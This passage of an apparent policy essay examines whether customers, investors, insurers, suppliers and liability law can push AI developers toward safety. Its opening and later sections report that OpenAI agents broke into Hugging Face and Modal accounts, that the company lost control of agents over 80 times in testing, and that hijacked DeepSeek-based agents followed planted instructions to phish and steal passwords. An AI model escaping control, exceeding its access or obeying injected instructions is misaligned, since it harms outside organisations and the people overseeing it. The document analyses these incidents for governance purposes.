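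The models had also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As early as May, OpenAI's agents had hijacked the accounts of Hugging Face users and probed the site for weaknesses, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) later reported. The two companies had an existing connection, since OpenAI had published open-weight models on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was not buying the models under test and had no say in how OpenAI tested them.

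#### Customers

OpenAI's customers as a group kept buying. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, 77 percent more than a year earlier, and that sales to businesses more than doubled. Growth had been slow in the first half of the year and picked up after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so one of the models involved in the attack seems to have helped sales.

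Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, and some cautious customers may have left. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 1,127 percent over the same year, but it was already growing quickly before July. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, so a customer who left OpenAI over the attack would not have had an obviously safer supplier.

#### Investors

OpenAI is privately held, so it has no daily share price for an event study, but its fundraising gives a rougher measure. In September, investors offered money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it first sought, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

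By Ehsan's figures, OpenAI's valuation was $150 billion, or 11 percent, lower than it wanted. This could include a penalty for the attack, but there are simpler explanations. Ehsan describes a gap between OpenAI's growth story and investors' appetite. AI shares had fallen in October on a report that the company's revenue was much lower than people had believed. The valuation a company first asks for is also partly a bargaining position.

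#### Insurers

Insurers responded more visibly, but mainly by reconsidering the policies they sell to possible victims. In *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, Snape (2026) called the attack another wake-up call for cyber insurers and brokers. By late August, insurers were adapting their policies, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). They had to decide whether an AI system acting on its own fits the usual definition of an attacker, and who is liable for the damage. If a policy covers only attacks by people, a company hacked by an escaped agent might receive nothing.

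If insurers raise premiums or narrow their cover for cyberattacks, the companies that might be attacked pay for it, and OpenAI bears little of the cost directly. An insurer that compensates a hacked client can often sue whoever caused the loss. If it won such a case against the developer, the developer would have to pay, but because of liability law rather than market discipline.

#### State governments

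State officials put more direct pressure on OpenAI. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

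California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models.

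California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about two minutes. A court could instead count, for example, each person OpenAI misled, and a million violations would cost $2.5 billion. The state's other demands may matter more. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

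A customer who disliked OpenAI's testing could stop buying, but California can ask a court to change the testing. The state could also demand documents, although it says OpenAI sent little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state's claims are still allegations, and it may lose the case.

OpenAI made some changes before California sued. It says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. Some of these steps may have been meant to reassure customers and investors, in which case private pressure had an effect that doesn't appear in the sales figures. But within two weeks of the announcement, states were also demanding answers, so it is hard to separate the influence of customers and investors from that of the states.

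### Whether the cost comes back to the developer

Supporters of market discipline could reply that harm to strangers eventually costs the developer money. Victims sue, regulators impose fines, and the public may turn against the company. Investors and insurers who expect these costs would have a reason to press for safety in advance.

#### Lawsuits

Lawsuits work best when victims know who harmed them and can prove it, and when the developer can pay. Suppose an accident would cost strangers $100 million, and they would have a 30 percent chance of winning full damages. The developer would expect to pay $30 million, so it would reject a $40 million safeguard even if the safeguard were certain to prevent the accident.

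When harm is spread across society, there may be nobody who can sue. *Whose Risks Count?* suggests this is one reason filings almost never mention disinformation or concentration of power, but do cover some discrimination and privacy risks, whose victims can bring claims. A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer could pay, and that limit caps the loss its investors and insurers have to consider.

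The fear of a ruinous lawsuit can still make a company very careful. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which either an accident or poor profits can ruin a firm. The firm may take more care than would be best for society if accidents are the main threat, but it cuts back on safety if poor profits are.

Frontier developers may be closer to the second situation. OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres in July, so it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly. It may reasonably worry more about falling behind its rivals than about a lawsuit from strangers.

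#### Fines and orders

The pollution studies suggest that investors respond to legal penalties. A large enough fine for harming third parties would therefore lower a company's value and give its shareholders a reason to want it to take more care. In a VoxEU summary of their work, *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues argue that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties, because reputational losses add nothing to the penalty in those cases.

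By their figures, firms that harmed customers or investors lost an average of 2.62 percent of their value, while the average fine for harming third parties was 0.19 percent of the firm's value. That fine would have to be about 14 times larger to cost shareholders as much.

For a company worth $1.25 trillion, a loss of 2.62 percent is about $33 billion. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover. On turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 0.12 percent of the company's value. An order to withdraw a model could cost much more, so the EU has more power than the size of the fine suggests.

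Past cases also suggest that companies change their behaviour when someone outside the market intervenes. *Whose Risks Count?* gives several examples. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. The researchers attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, rather than to disclosure to investors.

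Regulation can make it expensive for companies to harm people outside the contract, and investors may then add their own pressure. But those investors are responding to the law, so this is not a case of the market enforcing a voluntary standard.

#### The industry's reputation

Trout warns that a disaster at one AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, and compares this to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. Developers therefore have some reason to care about accidents even when none of the victims are customers.

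But each developer bears only part of that damage. Suppose a disaster at any one of five equally large developers would cost the industry $100 billion in lost business, shared equally. One of them could spend $30 million to reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would save the industry $100 million on average, but the developer's share would be only $20 million, so it would lose money if it paid the full $30 million itself.

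A shared reputation can also protect a careless company. In the months after the attack on Hugging Face, several developers disclosed that their own AI had behaved in unexpected ways (Ortutay, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI now argues that California is suing it over a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If customers accept this argument, they have less reason to leave OpenAI for a rival.

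Developers could deal with this by agreeing on stricter standards, since one careless developer can damage the whole industry's reputation. Concern about that reputation may have contributed to their December agreement with the White House on outside auditors, but California's lawsuit a few weeks earlier may have contributed too.

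## Developers that commercial pressure hardly reaches

Countries with no bank operating abroad adopted fewer of the Basel standards, perhaps because foreigners had little to withhold from them. Some AI developers are in a similar position, because they could still pay for more training if they lost every customer for their models or never had any.

### Four questions about exposure

Four questions give a rough idea of how far commercial pressure can reach a developer:

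1. Does it need outside customers for its AI?
2. Does it need money from outside investors or lenders?
3. Does it need insurance?
4. Does it need someone else's computers, chips or distribution?

A developer's dependence on others for customers, capital or computing power matters more when it could not quickly replace what it lost. Even then, dependence only makes pressure possible. OpenAI depends on others for all three, yet it kept growing after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

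| Developer | Outside customers | Outside capital | Insurance | Others' infrastructure or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sellers of models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Advertising company (Meta) | Hardly | Useful but not essential | Hardly | App stores |
| Part of a larger group (xAI in SpaceX) | Partly | Yes, through SpaceX | Hardly, for AI | App stores and resellers |
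| Chinese laboratory using domestic chips (DeepSeek) | Hardly | Yes, since June 2026 | No sign of it | Chips, increasingly Huawei's |
| Laboratory without products (Safe Superintelligence) | No | Yes | Hardly | Rented chips |
| State or military programme | No | No | No | Chips, and sometimes models |

#### Meta

Meta earned about 98 percent of its revenue from advertising in 2025, so it would lose little if businesses stopped using its models over a missing safety report. Advertisers could withhold far more, but a boycott they tried in July 2020 had little success. More than 1,000 of them stopped buying ads on Facebook to protest hate speech, yet the company's revenue that quarter was still 22 percent higher than a year earlier because it had millions of other advertisers. The boycotters also had a direct reason to care, since their ads could appear beside hateful posts. They would be much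 less embarrassed if Meta failed to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

Investors have little more influence. Meta borrows money, but its lenders can rely on its advertising income for repayment, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

App stores are probably the strongest pressure left. In January 2019 Apple disabled the internal iPhone apps that Facebook's staff used at work, because Facebook had misused its permission to distribute internal apps by giving the public an app that collected their data. Apple restored the staff apps within about a day. Apple could also reject an unsafe AI app, but removing WhatsApp would be much harder because so many of Apple's customers depend on it.

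#### xAI

xAI has its own data centres and its own social network, and its parent company also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. A company that needs a satellite launched has few alternatives to SpaceX and little reason to ask how xAI tests Grok. SpaceX's lenders similarly look at the whole group. American law requires launch companies to insure against damage to the public, which gives insurers an interest in SpaceX's rockets but not in its chatbot.

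xAI has proved most exposed to commercial pressure through its distributors. Apple rejected Grok's updates until xAI made changes, and Microsoft delayed Grok's full launch on Azure. SpaceX also depends on government contracts, but the US government has kept buying Grok despite its public failures.

#### DeepSeek

Until June 2026 DeepSeek took no outside investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund. It then raised about 50 billion yuan, 20 billion of it from Liang, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A second round reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at $91.7 billion (*China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, Yicai Global, 2026). Outsiders have therefore supplied about 135 billion yuan, or $20 billion.

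These investors have little power over DeepSeek. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that they put their money into partnerships that Liang controls and received no votes, except for a national AI fund that supplied about 2 percent of the first round. An investor could still have made an outside audit a condition of joining the second round, but DeepSeek could easily have replaced that investor, because demand was so strong that the company doubled its original target of 50 billion yuan.

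*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) attributes 27 percent of DeepSeek's second funding round to state-owned investors and describes reports of a planned stock market listing in 2027. A prospectus could tell outsiders more about DeepSeek's risks, as Anthropic's did about its own, but it would not necessarily give them more influence over the company.

Chips are a more serious constraint. DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which predicts that it will rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to serve users, and in December it published the code it uses to run one of its models on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Training is harder, and Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with it in June (Feng, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek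 model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, 2026), but DeepSeek plans to train its next major model on Huawei chips in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

Huawei could badly harm DeepSeek by refusing to supply it. But Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own and needs DeepSeek to prove that its chips work, so it has as little reason to cut DeepSeek off as Oracle has to cut off OpenAI. The Chinese government, which has ties to both companies, seems better placed than any private party to make DeepSeek follow a safety standard.

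#### A laboratory without products

Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. It has no customers to lose, so its investors and the companies that supply its chips are the only private parties with much influence over it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is both an investor and a chip supplier.

Investors have the most influence just before they pay. If a laboratory raises $3 billion and spends $1 billion a year, it can ignore its investors' wishes for most of three years unless they wrote conditions into the deal. Investors also have no sales figures by which to judge the laboratory. Their returns may depend on one very capable model, so they could easily see a safety delay as a threat to their whole investment. A chip supplier can apply pressure at any time but, like other suppliers, has reasons to keep a paying customer.

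#### State and military programmes

A government can pay for AI with taxes, cover its own losses, and do without app stores. Private companies can refuse to supply it, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon found other suppliers within months.

Open-weight models remove even that limited influence, because a military can download one and run it without the developer's help. Two US House committees examined Chinese military purchasing records for a report published in November 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes one tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another project that wanted models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A developer could neither see nor stop what the military did on such a network. Both projects planned to use existing models, but a state that trained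 its own would depend on private companies only for parts such as chips.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

Customers can judge only the models a developer offers them, so none could have refused the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A developer can profit from a model without selling it, by having it write code and run experiments. If this work helped the developer finish its next product two months sooner, and the product earned $5 billion a month, the developer would receive $10 billion of sales earlier. A customer who insisted on safety tests before buying the product would not affect that gain. That requirement might even encourage the developer to keep risky models internal for longer, because only models for sale would need the tests.

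The Seoul commitments cover development as well as release, but outsiders can't penalise a breach they don't know about. A cloud provider might notice a very large training run, but not if the company runs it in its own data centres.

Customers, investors and insurers could address this by setting conditions for the whole company instead of one product. An insurer could require audits of internal systems, or a large customer could ask for an audit that includes computing records, as Brundage and colleagues propose. This would work for OpenAI or Anthropic, which need customers, investors and insurers for other reasons, but not for a laboratory that has no customers and little need for insurance.

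### Open-weight releases

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers if someone finds a problem, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published a summary of its tests on 17 July, in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Everyone who downloaded the model in its first month had to decide without those results. Anyone running a copy could also bypass its safeguards, even if they had performed well in the tests.

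A boycott also costs a developer little when its users pay nothing. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS reports that both companies said they had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. If Airbnb dropped Qwen over safety, Alibaba would lose a well-known user but no sales.

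Customers further down the supply chain may not know whose model they are using. Anysphere built the model in its Cursor coding tool on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. A company that refused to buy from Moonshot for safety reasons could still have been using its work through Cursor.

Developers of open-weight models still need income. They can charge for running the models, sell related cloud services, or use their popularity to raise money from investors. Some are also beginning to charge large users. In the foreword to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, the committees' chairmen write that new licences require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements. Those companies could then put pressure on a developer by refusing to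 sign. The chairmen also write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with the support of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. That support would make losing such contracts easier to bear. The chairmen want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so their account of China's strategy should be read with some caution. The facts about Airbnb and DoorDash come from the companies themselves.

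Companies that use open-weight models are easier to pressure than the developers, because their customers and insurers can ask which models they run. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Dropping a bad model would protect DoorDash and its customers, but it would not stop a criminal from using another copy to attack people who are not the developer's customers. The House report cites public accounts that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

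### Whether bad test results reduced use

If users avoid unsafe models, the use of Chinese open-weight models should have suffered after CAISI criticised them. Its most damaging report came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two striking safety results:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
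- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Hijacking can hurt a business directly, so commercial users had good reason to take notice. The US commerce secretary also said publicly that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The best available figures on later use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The figures for 2025 and November 2026 are from 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, and those for September 2026 from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

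| Week | All tokens | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 24 November 2025 | 7.18 trillion | One of the nine most used | Not given |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (six of the top nine) | 19.2 trillion (three of the top nine) |

In one week of November 2025, two months after CAISI's report, Chinese models still had only a small share of the traffic on OpenRouter. The most used model that week came from xAI, whose Grok had publicly praised Hitler four months earlier. A year later, Chinese models had more than half of all the traffic, and two DeepSeek models ranked first and second.

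Use might have grown even faster without the report, so these figures don't rule out an effect. DeepSeek had also replaced the models that CAISI tested, and the newer ones may be safer. OpenRouter is only one service, and its figures leave out developers' own services, large clouds, private copies and consumer apps. Its users may also care more about price than a bank would. But the report clearly did not cause a general move away from DeepSeek.

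Low prices probably explain much of the growth. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower initial cost.

The slow start of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is only an apparent counterexample. A month after its release, the model had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. But the evaluation came out more than a month after the release, so it can't have caused the slow start. It also covered the model's abilities and censorship, not its safeguards. By November 2026 a newer Kimi model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter over the month.

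The results for GLM-5.2 suggest that customers may have some influence on Z.ai, mainly over risks to themselves. CAISI found that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that it would help build cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Hijacking harms the businesses that use a model, while cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly harm other people, so customer pressure would produce roughly this pattern. This is only one model, though, and Z.ai may have found hijacking easier to prevent.

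### Whether pressure moves business to careless developers

Commercial pressure that reaches only some developers could make safety worse. A developer that depends on cautious customers has to pay for audits and delays. Rivals that don't depend on such customers can skip both and charge less, so some business moves to the developers that commercial pressure hardly reaches.

Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much business moves and how much safer the standard makes the developers that follow it. Suppose exposed developers have 70 percent of the market and cause 3 units of harm a year for each percentage point, while exempt developers have 30 percent and cause 5 units for each point. Total harm is then 360 units a year. A strict standard would cut the exposed developers' rate from 3 units to 1, and a weak one would cut it to 2.5.

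| Business that moves to exempt developers | Harm under the strict standard | Harm under the weak standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 325 |
| 14 percentage points | 276 | 360 |
| 35 percentage points | 360 | 412.5 |

The strict standard leaves the public better off unless exposed developers lose half their business, but losing a fifth is enough to cancel the benefit of the weak one. The worst standard is therefore one that costs a lot and prevents little harm, such as an expensive certificate awarded for completing paperwork.

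The arithmetic leaves out two dangers. Exempt developers could spend their extra income on more capable models. The worst harms also may not depend on market share, because a single careless developer with a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

There is little sign so far that safety costs are making commercial customers switch developers. Chinese models gained traffic on OpenRouter when almost nobody was forcing American developers to meet a voluntary standard, so the cost of compliance can't explain much of the change. Anthropic, which had the best grade in the *AI Safety Index*, still takes the largest share of spending on OpenRouter for most kinds of task. The Pentagon is the clearest case of a customer moving to suppliers with fewer restrictions, but it objected to the restrictions themselves, not to a higher price.

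### How much of the industry is exposed

Supporters of market discipline can reply that the exempt developers matter little, because companies exposed to commercial pressure still earn and raise most of the money. Model sales largely support this argument. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year and OpenAI about $50 billion. Chinese developers have a much larger share of traffic than of income. On OpenRouter, one Anthropic model accounted for 22 percent of spending on writing code in November, while the leading Kimi model accounted for 10.1 percent and DeepSeek's for 5.2 percent.

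Anthropic's share sale raised about three and a half times as much as DeepSeek's two rounds together, including Liang's own money. At the sale price, Anthropic was worth about 16 times as much as DeepSeek.

The reply is weaker for companies that fund AI from other businesses. In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, more than Anthropic's record share sale raised. Not all of that is for frontier models, but Meta can repeat the spending without selling any models. Alphabet sells its models widely, so it is more exposed to commercial pressure than Meta, but it too earns most of its revenue from advertising. The developers that depend mainly on selling AI are essentially OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies.

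Revenue is also a poor measure of possible harm. Neither Airbnb's use of Qwen nor a criminal's adds to Alibaba's sales. Free models bring in very little revenue, but the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter, many of them open-weight, handle almost six times as many tokens as the leading American ones.

Developers exposed to commercial pressure could still make the public safer if they alone had the most dangerous capabilities, but their lead can be short. In spring 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported about five months later that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Defenders could use those months to repair software, but after that anyone could download a similarly capable model and remove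 its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

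## Laws that could strengthen private pressure

In 2000, after finding that few lenders took notice of its twelve standards, the Financial Stability Forum recommended that governments add "official incentives" to reinforce those of the market. One of its reasons, which applies directly to AI, was that market discipline might not fully deal with externalities such as the harm a weak financial system can do to other countries. Some of its proposals, such as having governments publish assessments or advise banks to be cautious, left the decision to private firms. Others had supervisors act directly, for example by refusing a licence. Writers on AI have proposed laws of both kinds.

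### Liability for harm to strangers

Customers don't pay for most of the harm a model does to other people, but liability law could make the developer pay for it. American law does this only in part. According to Noema, a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that taking it would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in frontier AI because the field is so new.

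Under no-fault liability, a victim would only have to show that the model caused the harm. If this raised the victim's chance of winning full damages for a $100 million accident from 30 to 70 percent, the developer would expect to pay $70 million instead of $30 million. A $40 million safeguard would then be worth buying, and the developer's insurers and shareholders would have a reason to ask for it.

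*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recommends no-fault liability for AI catastrophes. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. If liability didn't depend on negligence, insurers would gain less from hiding evidence and more from preventing accidents. Trout's precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways in those decades, so insurers probably didn't cause the whole decline.

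LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) proposes that a new law still let developers and their business customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no chance to negotiate.

Existing law may put some pressure on developers to follow voluntary standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. A victim could therefore cite a voluntary framework, such as NIST's, to show what a reasonable developer would have done. But Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company with the best practices of its industry. Developers could then limit their liability by keeping the industry's standards low, which is a reason to be wary of standards they write themselves.

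No-fault liability would not help a victim who can't trace the harm to a model, and it can't make a developer pay more than it owns. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would address the second problem by making frontier developers share liability for each other's catastrophes. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals, and they might set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. A careful developer could fairly object to paying for a rival's mistake, especially if it had no power to inspect the rival.

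Legislators have shown interest in AI liability but passed little. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that such laws would set back American AI. Neither bill appears to have become law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one blueprint for governing frontier AI for endorsing liability for severe harm in a single sentence of principle, without a standard that a court could apply.

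The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent accidents with AI agents, some during testing, have renewed calls for a replacement. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software and applies from 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

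### Compulsory insurance

Insurers can discipline only developers that need insurance. A law could require developers to buy it, but Trout argues that whether this would help depends on the law's details. He contrasts two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
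| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for harms such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Insurers owned by the developer | Allowed | Banned |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve little. Several insurers competing for a new market would keep their checks light and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers.

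The narrow version would force an insurer to study catastrophes before they happened, because waiting for claims would be too expensive. But an insurer would be hard to find. From conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit, but probably none would cover much more than $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Governments would threaten to make insurance companies cover developers through a joint pool if the developers didn't form one. The mutual would probably charge less, and developers could lend it their engineers. Frontier developers could afford even a 10 percent premium. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue.

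But a $2 billion limit is far below the cost of the worst disasters. In the earlier $1 trillion example, an insurer with this limit would gain only $1 million a year from halving the risk, while society would gain $500 million. For a $2 billion accident with a 1 percent chance each year, halving the risk would save the insurer $10 million a year, as much as it would save society. The narrow mandate would therefore work best against accidents that cost about as much as the policy limit.

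Even if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, as skeptics suspect, Trout argues that a crude premium based on a company's size would make it expensive to release models quickly and widely. He adds that insurers can require specific safeguards even when they can't price them. Cyber insurers already require multi-factor authentication. He also accepts that effective private oversight could discourage governments from building their own expertise. No American law appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes.

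### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might take on risks that insurers refuse. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to spread the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes:

1. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon.
3. If a defined AI disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors lose some or all of it.
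4. If no disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The coupon would depend partly on an independent index of the developer's safety, much as a company's interest rate depends on its credit rating. AI Frontiers estimates the coupon like this:

coupon = expected yearly loss + risk multiple × expected yearly loss

With an expected loss of 2 percent and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover between them.

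A developer that paid a premium of 10 percent instead of 14 percent on $100 million of insurance cover would save $4 million a year. That could pay for a fairly thorough audit, but not for safety work costing $100 million. Any developer that scored well would get the saving, so a lenient index would reward the wrong companies.

The disaster that triggers the bond's payout is hard to define. A court's decision that the developer was responsible would be an accurate trigger but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power, would allow a quick payout but might not involve any harm. The bond could instead pay when losses across the industry passed a threshold, but then each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

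Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely coincide with a stock market crash, whereas an AI disaster probably would coincide with a fall in AI shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors in AI catastrophe bonds could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. It adds that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest the risk was higher than people thought. However, buyers might stay away because they distrust the index or the definition of a disaster. Regulators could make the bonds compulsory, but no developer appears to have issued one even voluntarily.

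### A state backstop modelled on nuclear power

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, because an accident could cost far more than any operator or insurer could pay. Reddy describes how the Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a joint pool. If an accident cost more than this insurance covered, every operator had to contribute, and the government acted as a backstop to both layers.

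The contributions gave each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, and Reddy says this is partly why the industry created its own body to oversee safety. The pool's engineers inspected plants and set premiums based on what they found. Trout reports that insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which was roughly right, while a government report from the same period put it at 1 in 20,000.

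Suppose five AI developers had a similar scheme, and an accident at one of them cost $100 billion. Insurance might pay the first $2 billion and the developers $10 billion each, leaving $48 billion for the government. An inspection that lowered one developer's yearly chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million a year to each of the other four. They could easily afford a demanding audit of their rival.

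The government's $48 billion would have the opposite effect, because no developer would lose any of it. Trout (2024) suggests that the government charge for its protection through a compulsory fee on each large training run. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the amount of computing a run uses, adjusted for better methods. But two developers with equally large training runs would then pay the same, even if one was much more careful. In a later paper, Trout points out a similar weakness in America's oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. The tax doesn't reward careful companies, so he thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

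Reactors also suited this scheme better than AI models do. Their designs changed slowly, and it was usually clear when a reactor had caused the damage. If a terrorist used a model's advice for one of many steps towards a biological attack, victims would struggle to prove that the developer was responsible. Reddy thinks that developers would have to keep better records and that the law might have to presume in some cases that the model was a cause. Insurers would also need to know more about their clients. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most basic failure in the market for AI insurance, because the other failures would be easier to fix once insurers could see which models their clients used and how the clients controlled them.

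### Licensed verifiers

Licensed verifiers would supply some of that information. The state would decide what counts as safe enough and license private organisations to check whether developers meet that standard. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that this would let an insurance market develop, because insurers currently have no trusted independent assessment to rely on.

Weil lists several attempts to put the idea into law:

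- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. It failed.
- Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't protect it completely.
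- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

As of September, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December.

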